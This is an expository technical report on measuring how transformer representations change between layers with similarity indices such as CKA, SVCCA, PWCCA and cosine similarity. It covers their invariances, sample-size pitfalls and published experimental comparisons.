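# Measuring how much a transformer's internal representations change between layers: CKA, SVCCA and related similarity indices

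## What is compared when two layers are compared

A representational similarity index is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how alike two sets of neural-network activations are. Researchers feed a fixed batch of inputs through a network, record the internal values at two places, and compute the index from the two recordings. The best-known indices are singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA, 2017) and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for comparing networks. Both can compare two unrelated networks or two layers of the same network. When the layers belong to the same network, the score is used to measure how much the representation changes between them. This report covers transformers, the architecture of today's language models and many image models.

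### The residual stream

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. No layer replaces a vector outright. It computes an update and adds it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the token's vector on entering layer l, and f is everything the layer computes. The layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer, which works on each token separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update as the sum of their outputs.

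*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the output of every sublayer so far, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives. Only vectors of the same length can be added, so every layer works with the same number of coordinates, d. In Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 28 layers, d is 3,584. The coordinates also correspond across layers. The value in coordinate 17 after layer 20 is its value after layer 10 plus whatever layers 11 to 20 added to it.

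The choice of axes is still arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. But such a rotation applies to all the layers at once, so it preserves the relation between layer 10 and layer 20. The updates are additive, but the function f contains nonlinear steps and normalization, so a later layer is not a linear function of an earlier one, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* emphasizes.

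### From activations to a similarity map

Comparing two layers requires an activation matrix from each. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes the usual form, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. For a transformer, the matrix has n rows, each representing a token or a text, and d columns. Each row must represent the same token or text at both layers. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026), for instance, stacks the same token positions in the same order at every site it compares.

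Most indices then require centering, which means subtracting each column's mean from that column. As *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) explains, adding a constant vector to every row then has no effect on the score, because centering removes it.

The Gram matrix XXᵀ of a centered activation matrix X is the n by n table of inner products between the rows of X. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the rows, and the whole matrix determines every angle and distance between them. Its size depends only on the number of texts, so 512 texts give a 512 by 512 matrix whether the layer has 300 or 3,000 coordinates. CKA is the cosine between two layers' Gram matrices, each treated as one long vector.

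Scoring every pair of layers in a model with L layers gives an L by L table called a similarity map, which papers usually print as a heatmap. The diagonal is bright because every layer scores 1 with itself. A narrow bright band along the diagonal means that layers resemble their neighbours but few other layers. A bright square means that a run of consecutive layers all score high with one another.

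Raw counts of similar layer pairs can mislead because a map contains many more non-adjacent pairs than adjacent ones. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, computed CKA maps for thirteen language models. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found 125 non-adjacent pairs and 26 adjacent pairs with a score of at least 0.8, and they stress the ratio of 4.8 to 1. But a 28-layer map contains 351 non-adjacent pairs and only 27 adjacent ones. Non-adjacent layers in this model are often similar, but adjacent layers are much more likely to be, with 96% of adjacent pairs reaching the threshold compared with 36% of non-adjacent pairs.

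### Choices that change the score

Two people can compare the same two layers with the same index and get different numbers, because they filled the activation matrix differently.

One choice is whether a row stands for a token or for a text. Usama and Jung took 512 texts of 128 tokens each and averaged the vectors within each text, leaving 512 rows instead of 65,536. This did no visible harm for most of their models. But in Mistral-7B, 68.4% of the variance across positions sits in the top 5% of positions, against 14–16% in models with standard attention, and averaging removes such differences. Usama and Jung used the layer comparisons to decide which half of the layers to delete. After deletion and some retraining, Mistral's perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text; lower is better) was 32.2 with averaged rows and 29.9 with CKA on individual tokens. This gap is only suggestive,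 because the two results have standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.9, and the paper's selection rule assigns Mistral a different index for the averaged run, so averaging may not be the only thing that changed.

Averaging also makes the score depend on text length. The more vectors are averaged, the more their individual differences cancel, and *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) reports the resulting length dependence for cosine similarity. Both layers process the same texts, but if those texts vary in length, some rows still average many more vectors than others.

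Whether to include the first token is a separate decision. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in many language models, one layer amplifies this token's activations until they are hundreds or even thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. While debugging, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* that when the average included the first position, the cosine between the vectors of almost any two words was near 1.000, even for random pairs. He excluded that position from then on. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found such extreme values in Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models only when the input began with the special beginning-of-sequence marker.

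Comparing layers using only one token per text can also be misleading. Encoder models such as RoBERTa begin every text with the same classification token, whose vector is identical for every text before the first layer. Centering therefore turns that token's input activation matrix into zeros. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) accordingly found a CKA near zero between the input and output of RoBERTa's first layer. This low value results from the lack of variation in the input, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the first layer greatly changes the representation.

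The similarity score also depends on where in the layer one measures. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) records the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers, which are updates to the residual stream rather than the stream itself. Neighbouring updates lack the shared content that neighbouring points on the stream inherit from earlier layers. Finally, the score depends on the software. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, needed twelve names to cover the versions of CKA in five code packages, and these versions gave widely different scores for the same two datasets.

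### Rotation, stretching, and content gained or lost

Suppose d is 2 and four tokens, A to D, are at the corners of a rectangle four units wide and two units high. The table shows where a layer might move them.

| Token | Before | Rotated by 90° | Stretched | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |
| B | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (2, 0) |
| C | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) | (−2, 0) |
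| D | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 0) |
| CKA with "Before" | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Rotating the rectangle leaves A two units from B and four from C. Every inner product also stays the same, so the Gram matrix does not change.

Stretching here halves the horizontal coordinates and doubles the vertical ones. The four tokens land on the same four spots as after the rotation, but in a different arrangement, and A's nearest neighbour changes from B to C. The two cases would look identical in a plot without token labels, which is why the rows of the two activation matrices have to list the same tokens in the same order.

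Flattening removes the vertical direction, so A and B now coincide, and no later layer can separate them again by operating on this vector alone. CKA is still 0.97 because the lost direction held only a fifth of the variance. Read from right to left, the same columns show content being gained, since A and B start out identical and end up different. Rotation and stretching can't separate them, because they map equal vectors to equal vectors, but attention can. A word that occurs in two sentences starts from the same row of the embedding table both times, and its two vectors diverge once attention adds information from their contexts.

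A real layer may do all of this at once, in thousands of dimensions.

### What an index leaves out on purpose

An index is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to either representation does not change the score. Klabunde and colleagues note that two representations that differ only by such a transformation are equivalent under that index.

- *Scaling* multiplies every entry of an activation matrix by one positive number. Angles stay the same and distances all grow or shrink by the same factor.
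- *Rotation*, which in this literature includes reflection, replaces X by XU, where U is an orthogonal matrix. It keeps both lengths and angles.
- *Invertible linear maps* replace X by XA for any invertible matrix A. They include rotation and stretching in any combination, and in general they keep neither distances nor angles.

CKA is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling, while the classical canonical correlation indices are invariant to all invertible linear maps. This is why CKA falls to 0.47 in the stretched column, where plain canonical correlation would still give a perfect match. Flattening is not invertible, so it lies outside all three classes.

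Kornblith and colleagues observe that an index invariant to both rotation and the rescaling of individual coordinates is invariant to every invertible linear map, the widest class. This is because any invertible matrix factors into a rotation, a rescaling of the separate axes and another rotation.

Researchers disagreed about which class of transformations a similarity index should ignore. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, argued for the widest class because, if the next layer begins with a weight matrix, that matrix can undo A and leave the network's output unchanged. This argument is somewhat weaker for a residual stream, where the stretched vector also passes to all later layers and each of them would need compensating weights. Kornblith and colleagues objected for a different reason. Stretching affects training by gradient descent, and networks that start from different random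 weights end up with similar directions of largest variance, so the variance along a direction is information that an index should keep.

They also proved that an index invariant to invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations when the width is at least the number of rows and the rows are linearly independent. This is common with language models. Usama and Jung's matrices for Qwen2.5-7B have 512 rows and 3,584 columns, so such an index would typically score any two layers as identical.

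Invariance to rotation was much less controversial, given what the indices were for. Kornblith and colleagues wanted to know whether networks trained from different random starts learn similar representations, and which layers correspond in networks of different design. Coordinate 5 of one network does not correspond to coordinate 5 of another. Even two networks that compute the same thing may number their neurons differently, and renumbering is a special case of rotation. If the widths also differ, the coordinates can't be compared one by one. *Unraveling Syntax* uses CKA this way, to compare models that differ in their random seed.

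None of this holds between two layers of one residual stream, where the coordinates correspond. Klabunde and colleagues mention a similar case, word vectors whose axes run between fixed opposites such as "bright" and "dark". They say it makes no sense to treat rotated copies of these vectors as equivalent.

### Comparing each token with itself

Shared coordinates permit a simpler measurement. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, take one token's vectors at layers l and m and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

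cos(h(l), h(m)) = h(l)·h(m) / (|h(l)| |h(m)|)

The sample-wise cosine similarity of two layers is the average, over all tokens, of the cosine between each token's vectors at the two layers. It runs from −1 to 1 and needs no Gram matrix, because it doesn't compare tokens with each other. Multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change it, but rotating one layer's vectors generally does. For the four tokens in the table, the average cosine with the starting position is 0 after the rotation, 0.80 after the stretching and 0.89 after the flattening. The rotation therefore gives the lowest cosine similarity of the three, although CKA treats it as no change.

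However, a layer can also produce a low cosine without a rotation, by adding enough new content to turn the vector away from its old direction. The cosine also doesn't measure length, so it can be high even when the vector has doubled in length. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore reports, alongside the cosine, the length of the update divided by the length of the vector it is added to.

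Centering also affects cosine similarity. Jiang and colleagues subtract the mean over all samples before taking cosines, while *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses uncentered vectors. If all tokens share one large component, the uncentered cosine stays high regardless of the rest of the vector.

A similarity map can show cosines instead of CKA scores. Jiang and colleagues drew two such maps for DeiT-S, a small image transformer with 384 coordinates per layer. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, each early layer's vectors were similar only to those of nearby layers, while the later layers were all similar to one another because they hardly changed the vectors' direction. When it was trained on the much larger ImageNet, only nearby layers were similar throughout the network. In both maps, the vectors of layers far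 apart were almost at right angles.

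## SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA, 2017 to 2018

Sample-wise cosine similarity only makes sense if the coordinates of the two layers match one by one. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, doesn't require this match. It looks for weighted sums of one layer's coordinates that are correlated with weighted sums of the other's. Maithra Raghu and two sets of co-authors adapted CCA to neural networks in 2017 and 2018. They worked with image classifiers and recurrent language models rather than transformers, but the algorithms work on any pair of activation matrices.

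### Canonical correlation analysis

Let X and Y be the centered activation matrices of two layers, with one row per token. A vector w of d weights turns X into Xw, a list of n numbers, one per token. A vector s does the same for Y. CCA chooses w and s so that the two lists correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max ⟨Xw, Ys⟩ / (|Xw| |Ys|)

This maximum is the first canonical correlation. CCA then finds the next most correlated pair of lists, requiring each new list to be uncorrelated with the earlier lists from its own layer. For two layers with d coordinates each, this gives d canonical correlations between 0 and 1, in decreasing order.

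The canonical correlations can be computed without searching for the weights. In the method Kornblith and colleagues describe, one replaces the columns of X with uncorrelated, unit-length columns that span the same space, giving Q_X, does the same for Y to get Q_Y, and computes the product Q_XᵀQ_Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of this product, the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions. Klabunde and colleagues list two standard ways to summarize the correlations in one number, the mean of the correlations and the mean of their squares.

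Neither mean changes under an invertible linear map. If a layer turns X into XA, any list Xw can still be obtained from XA with the weights A⁻¹w, because XA(A⁻¹w) = Xw. Conversely, any list obtained from XA can also be obtained from X. CCA therefore searches the same candidates at every step and finds the same correlations.

Rotating a representation does not change its CCA similarity to another. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, built a recurrent network that only rotates its internal state at each step, and ran it 1,000 times from random starting states. The states at every step were equivalent to those at the last step under CCA, but mostly showed no similarity under cosine or Euclidean distance.

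CCA rescales every direction to the same length before comparing them, so a direction with a millionth of a layer's variance counts as much as the direction with the most. Small numerical disturbances can considerably change the correlation of such a low-variance direction.

### SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, dealt with this by discarding the small directions first:

1. Center both activation matrices.
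2. Take the singular value decomposition of each, which gives perpendicular directions ordered by how much the layer varies along them.
3. In each layer, keep the leading directions that together hold 99% of the variance.
4. Run CCA on the two reduced matrices.
5. Add up the canonical correlations and divide by the number of directions kept in the smaller of the two.

In *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, Sankaran (2021) describes a version of step 3 that keeps a fixed number of directions instead of enough to explain a fixed share of the variance. Sankaran notes that truncation also avoids inverting a very large covariance matrix.

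Even the 99% threshold is ambiguous. Variance along a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value, but the appendix of the SVCCA paper adds up the singular values without squaring them. The difference could matter a lot in a language model where one token's vector is a thousand times longer than the others. Suppose 999 token vectors have length 1 and one has length 1,000, all mutually perpendicular. The long vector accounts for 99.9% of the variance, so a 99% threshold keeps one direction if the singular values are squared and about 980 if they aren't.

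Because step 5 divides by the number of directions in the smaller layer, SVCCA can give a perfect score even when one layer has lost directions that the other has. In the four-token example, flattening the rectangle leaves one direction, which correlates perfectly with the horizontal direction of the original. The correlations sum to 1, and dividing by one direction gives a score of 1, although half of the original directions are gone.

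Raghu and colleagues discuss a similar case in which layer A has 50 directions, layer B has the same 50 plus 150 of noise, and layer C has the same 50 plus 150 other useful ones. Plain CCA gives the pair A and B the same score as the pair A and C, and they present the truncation step as the remedy. Truncation does reduce B to 50 directions while leaving C with 200. But the final average still equals 1 for both pairs because it divides by 50 each time, so anyone using SVCCA to measure change between layers should report the number of directions kept alongside the score.

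### Layers settle from the bottom up

Raghu and colleagues used the index mainly to follow training. They trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10 and compared every layer, at several points during training, with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final representations first and higher layers followed, except for the very top ones. The layers of a stacked LSTM language model trained on the Penn Treebank converged in the same order.

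If the lower layers finish early, training them to the end wastes computation. The researchers tested this by freezing layers one after another. In the convolutional network, they froze each layer after a fraction of the training time equal to its position divided by the number of layers. In the residual network, they froze whole blocks on a similar schedule. In curves averaged over ten runs, freezing saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. This is useful support for the idea that lower layers finish early, because accuracy doesn't depend on SVCCA. But it doesn't show that the frozen layers had stopped changing. Stopping early can help a network generalize for other reasons, and the researchers compare the effect to early stopping.

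In the same maps, the residual network, which adds each block's output to a running representation as a transformer does, showed stripes of high similarity between layers and their predecessors. Raghu and colleagues attribute the stripes to the connections that carry the earlier representation forward. Batch normalization layers, which rescale each coordinate, had a similarity of almost 1 with the layer before them. It was slightly below 1 because rescaling changed which directions SVCCA kept to explain 99% of the variance.

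Another experiment used SVCCA to compare two convolutional networks trained from different random starts and find the directions they shared most strongly in a given layer. In a fully connected layer with 512 neurons, projecting the output onto the 25 leading directions, without retraining, gave nearly the same accuracy as using all 512 dimensions. Matching this accuracy with randomly chosen neurons, or with the most active ones, took many more dimensions. Each useful direction was also spread over several neurons, since projecting the top 20 directions onto the 100 neurons most important to them reduced accuracy.

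### Weighting the correlations instead

If a network's performance depends mostly on 25 directions in a layer, a mean over hundreds of canonical correlations mostly describes the other directions. Morcos and colleagues studied how those other directions behave during training by comparing a layer at each point in training with its final state, for image networks on CIFAR-10 and recurrent language models on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after performance had levelled off.

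Morcos and colleagues then compared an early point in training with the halfway point, took the 100 directions with the highest correlation and the 100 with the lowest, and tracked both groups through the rest of training. The top 100 stayed stable, while the bottom 100 quickly lost their correlation with the layer's later states. The researchers concluded that the stable group is signal and the unstable group is probably noise that the network doesn't need. "Noise" is an inference from the flat performance curve, since they did not remove the unstable directions to see whether accuracy fell.

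Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps all the directions but replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the projection of the first layer's activations onto the i-th canonical direction, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of that layer's activation matrix. The weight αᵢ is large when these columns align strongly with hᵢ, so directions that account for more of the representation get more weight.

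Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared the plain CCA mean, SVCCA and PWCCA on artificial data with 200 neurons and 2,000 datapoints. Between 20 and 199 of the dimensions carried a signal that both datasets shared, up to a rotation, and the rest carried weak, unrelated noise. As the number of signal dimensions fell, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the shared structure, SVCCA did somewhat better, and PWCCA stayed largely stable. The test favours PWCCA because the noise was designed to be weak. They justify this choice with evidence from network compression, where small weights can usually be removed, but a direction with little variance could still matter to a later layer.

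Measurements with projection-weighted CCA confirmed that the lower layers of recurrent networks settle earlier in training than the higher layers. In a deeper network, the unweighted mean of the CCA correlations gave noticeably different results. Cosine and Euclidean distance showed the same bottom-up order with more scatter, so the finding doesn't depend on using an index that is invariant to invertible linear transformations.

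Coordinates don't correspond between separate networks. In groups of five image networks, PWCCA showed that networks trained on correct labels became more alike in their later layers than networks trained on shuffled labels, a difference that didn't show up in cosine or Euclidean distance. Wider networks were also more similar to one another. The correlation between the distance separating networks and their test accuracy was −0.96, although width may well drive both.

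PWCCA is invariant to fewer transformations than CCA. Kornblith and colleagues list it as invariant to uniform scaling but not to rotation, because each weight is a sum of absolute dot products with the layer's individual coordinates. Suppose two layers have canonical correlations of 1 and 0, and the shared direction has dot products of 1 and 0 with the first layer's two coordinates, while the other direction has dot products of 0.71 and 0.71. The weights are then 1 and 1.41, and PWCCA is 0.41. Rotating the first layer's axes by 45° swaps the two weights and raises PWCCA to 0.59, although the information in both layers is unchanged.

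PWCCA still cannot detect rotation. If one layer is a rotated copy of the other, every canonical correlation is 1, and so is any weighted mean of them. The index is also asymmetric, because the weights come from only one layer. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations removes the dependence on axes and turns PWCCA into the share of one layer's variance that a linear regression on the other explains.

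The *Introduction* tutorial from the authors' GitHub repository, as copied on notebook.community, compares the summaries on real activations. These come from the 500-neuron second hidden layer of two networks trained separately on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and cover 10,000 test images. The last column gives the scores for unrelated, same-sized arrays of random numbers.

| Summary | Two trained networks | Random numbers |
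|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the 20 highest | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA, keeping 20 directions | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

### Too few tokens

Two sets of unrelated random numbers have a mean canonical correlation of 0.19 even with twenty times as many datapoints as neurons. The correlation rises as the number of datapoints falls, until it provides no information about the layers.

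Suppose first that X and Y are not centered and that each has n linearly independent rows, with n no larger than d. For any list t of n numbers, the equation Xw = t has a solution, because it sets n independent conditions on at least n unknown weights. So does Ys = t. Both layers can therefore produce t, and ρ₁ = 1. The same argument applies to each further list perpendicular to the earlier ones, so all n correlations equal 1, whatever the layers contain. Centering removes one dimension, which leaves n − 1 correlations, all equal to 1, and extends the failure to n = d + 1.

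Kornblith and colleagues use the same freedom to prove that every index with this invariance fails when n is smaller than d. They add rows to X and Y until both are square and invertible, and call the results X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible and satisfies XA = Y, so the two layers differ only by an invertible linear map.

CCA can be forced to return correlations of exactly 1 even when there are more tokens than coordinates in each layer. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016), in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, point out that if both layers have width d and the number of tokens n is less than 2d, at least 2d − n of the correlations are exactly 1. This happens because each layer's coordinates span a d-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space, and two such subspaces must overlap when n is less than 2d. Centering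 reduces the available dimensions to n − 1, which forces one more correlation to equal 1.

Above that point the correlations can fall below 1, but chance still inflates them. The mean squared canonical correlation equals the average share of variance that a regression of one layer's rescaled directions on the other layer explains. A regression on d unrelated predictors explains about d/(n − 1) of the variance by luck. For a transformer with d = 4,096, this gives:

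| Tokens | Correlations forced to 1 | Mean squared correlation of unrelated layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4,097 | all 4,096 | 1.00 |
| 6,000 | at least 2,193 | 0.68 |
| 8,193 | none | 0.50 |
| 40,960 | none | 0.10 |
| 409,600 | none | 0.01 |

The tutorial on notebook.community recommends a random baseline and five to ten times as many datapoints as neurons, or 20,480 to 40,960 tokens for the 4,096 neurons here. The baseline is essential because even with 40,960 tokens, unrelated layers have a mean squared correlation of 0.10. Song and colleagues found similar inflation with 20 coordinates per dataset and three genuine correlations. Their estimates from 200 samples were still too inflated to show how many correlations were genuine.

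These figures also assume independent samples. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so comparing a language model's layers probably requires more samples. Collecting 40,960 rows takes 320 texts of 128 tokens if each row is a token, but 40,960 texts if each row is the average of a text.

### What truncation costs

SVCCA avoids part of this problem because it runs CCA only on the directions it keeps, not on all 4,096 coordinates. If it keeps 500 directions in each layer, 1,001 tokens are enough to prevent forced correlations, and 5,001 tokens lower the chance level to 0.10.

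But a 99% variance threshold can still leave many directions. If 700 remain in each layer and the sample is 1,000 tokens, the two 700-dimensional spaces lie within the 999 dimensions left after centering. They must therefore overlap in at least 401 dimensions, so the SVCCA score is at least 0.57 even for unrelated layers. Song and colleagues show that to avoid this, the numbers of directions kept in the two datasets must add up to no more than the number of samples.

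Song and colleagues prove that keeping more directions never lowers any individual canonical correlation, so keeping too many exaggerates similarity. Keeping too few can discard what the layers share, because the directions kept are those with the most variance within each layer, and these may not be the ones that correlate between layers. In one of their simulations, with 30 samples and 20 coordinates per dataset, three shared signals were weaker than two unrelated ones. Keeping five directions worked best. Keeping more inflated the correlations, and keeping fewer made the genuine ones too small.

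The MNIST figures show the same effect. The 20 highest correlations average 0.96 when CCA can use all 500 directions, but 0.73 when it can use only 20. The overall score still rises from 0.41 to 0.73 because truncation also removes hundreds of low correlations from the average. Kornblith and colleagues tried several truncation thresholds besides 99% on small image networks, and SVCCA failed to identify the corresponding layers of two separately trained networks at any of them.

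Because of truncation, SVCCA also ignores an invertible linear map only if truncation keeps the same subspace before and after the map. For example, four tokens might lie at the corners of a rectangle 400 units wide and 2 high, which a layer rescales to 2 wide and 400 high. Plain CCA gives 1, since the map is invertible. SVCCA keeps only the horizontal direction before the layer and only the vertical direction after it. The tokens' coordinates along these two directions are uncorrelated, so the score is 0.

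SVCCA is fully invariant to rotation, because a rotation leaves every singular value unchanged and SVCCA therefore keeps the same content. It is only partly invariant to stretching, which can change the singular values and so change which directions are kept. CKA weights directions by their variance instead of discarding some of them, so it remains usable when there are fewer tokens than coordinates.

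## Centered kernel alignment, 2019

CCA matches directions in two layers without regard to how much the layers vary along them. Kornblith and colleagues instead compared the tokens with one another inside each layer, then compared the two resulting tables. Their formula, linear CKA, equals the RV coefficient, which Yves Escoufier introduced in the 1970s to compare two tables of measurements on the same samples. Ecologists and food scientists still use it. Kornblith and colleagues' new contributions in 2019 were the argument that it suits neural networks better than CCA does, and a test to support that argument.

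### Three ways to write one number

Let X and Y be the centered activation matrices of two layers, with Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Multiplying matching entries of K and L and summing the products gives tr(XXᵀYYᵀ). This sum is large when pairs of tokens with large inner products in one layer also have large inner products in the other. Dividing it by (n − 1)², where n is the number of tokens, gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and co-authors proposed in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent.

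HSIC grows when either layer's vectors get longer. Dividing by the sizes of the two Gram matrices removes this dependence and leaves the cosine between them:

CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The second form compares coordinates instead of tokens. The trace of a product stays the same when its last factor moves to the front, so tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY), which is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. Applying this to the denominator as well gives:

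CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is n − 1 times the covariance between one coordinate of the second layer and one coordinate of the first. CKA sums the squares of these covariances over all pairs of coordinates, so it doesn't match coordinate 17 of one layer with coordinate 17 of the other. For the stretched rectangle in the four-token example, both diagonal entries of YᵀX are 8 and the rest are 0. The numerator is therefore 128 and the denominator is 272, which gives the score of 0.47 stated earlier.

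The two forms always give the same score, but they use matrices of different sizes. With 65,536 tokens and 3,584 coordinates, a Gram matrix has 4.3 billion entries, while YᵀX has 12.8 million.

The third form shows what CKA weights most heavily. It uses each layer's principal components, the same variance-ordered directions that SVCCA truncates. Let uᵢ be the list of the tokens' positions along the i-th direction of X, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the variance along that direction. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Then:

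CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is the squared correlation between the tokens' positions along the two directions, and linear CKA weights it in proportion to the product of the two variances. The mean squared canonical correlation is the same double sum with every weight set to 1, divided by the number of directions. Kornblith and colleagues also show that a penalized version of CCA connects the two indices. For layers of equal width and with suitable normalization, it gives the mean squared canonical correlation when the penalty is zero and approaches linear CKA as the penalty on both layers grows.

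Because the weights are products of variances, a single direction with very high variance can dominate the score. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) point out in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* that CKA then approaches the squared cosine between the two layers' first principal components.

### A direction shrunk tenfold

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and the next layer shrinks the second one tenfold. Its variance falls by a factor of 100, so the variances are 1 and 1 before the change and 1 and 0.01 after it:

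CKA = (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.01) / (√2 × √1.0001) ≈ 0.71

Both canonical correlations are still 1, and so is their mean. The first direction now holds just over 99% of the second layer's variance, so SVCCA discards the other direction and also gives 1, the value of the single remaining correlation.

The second layer in this example keeps all the information in the first, since multiplying its second direction by ten restores the original layer. Whether 0.71 is the better value therefore depends on whether the size of a direction matters. Two variations on the example support CKA. In both, the second layer still has variances of 1 and 0.01, but one of its directions now carries content unrelated to the first layer.

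| What the second layer keeps | Mean CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 1 | 0.714 |
| Only the large direction | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| Only the small direction | 0.5 | 0.007 |

CCA gives the same score whether the direction the layers share accounts for most of the second layer's variance or very little of it. Kornblith and colleagues raise this objection to every index that is invariant to invertible linear maps. But in the table, replacing the low-variance direction entirely lowers CKA by only 0.007, so a high CKA is poor evidence that a layer's low-variance content survived.

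### Why ignore rotation but not stretching

The invariances given earlier follow from the first formula. If U is an orthogonal matrix, then (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. A score of 1 can therefore mean that the representation rotated between the layers or that it did not change. Uniform scaling multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. A general invertible map A turns the Gram matrix into XAAᵀXᵀ, which is usually not proportional to XXᵀ, so the score changes.

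Kornblith and colleagues' objection that stretching affects training does not apply to rotation. Rotating the inputs of a linear network does not change the course of gradient descent. If a nonlinear network's initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussians, applying a fixed rotation to the activations does not change the distribution of training trajectories. These results do not hold for arbitrary linear maps. Even in a linear network, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the input varies most, so stretching the input changes what the network learns early and, if training stops soon enough, what it learns at all.

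"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" adds that distances between examples carry useful information. Style transfer, for instance, works by measuring distances between images' activations in a trained network, and these distances depend mainly on the directions of large variance.

### Matching layers across random starts

Kornblith and colleagues tested the indices on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and differing only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they used each index to find the most similar layer in another copy. A good index should identify the layer at the same depth. The test excluded the output layer, which left nine candidates, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

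Kornblith et al. repeated the test on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, alternating between attention and feed-forward, so guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. The last column below gives the results for the residual stream after each sublayer has added its output.

| Index | Image networks, % correct | Transformers, % correct |
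|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared CCA correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |

On the image networks, linear CKA almost always found the right layer, while the CCA family did about as well as guessing or worse. The normalization matters a great deal here, since linear HSIC, which is CKA without the denominator, found the right layer only 22.2% of the time.

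The transformer results are much less favourable to linear CKA. Every index did much better than chance, but on the residual stream, linear CKA scored below plain CCA and PWCCA. Two conditions that had hurt CCA were absent, since all the sublayers have the same width and there were plenty of tokens. People often say that CKA identifies corresponding layers and CCA does not, but this is true only of the convolutional networks in the paper, not of its only transformers.

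The ranking also depends on where in the sublayer the representations are measured. Each sublayer normalizes its input, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, applies attention or the feed-forward network, then adds the result to the stream. Linear CKA's accuracy was 78.6% just before the learned scaling and 95.6% after it. CCA (using squared correlations) scored 87.8% at both points because it is invariant to invertible linear maps, including this rescaling. The scaling evidently introduced differences between attention and feed-forward sublayers that were consistent across random initializations and appeared as a checkerboard in CKA maps, but that CCA could not detect.

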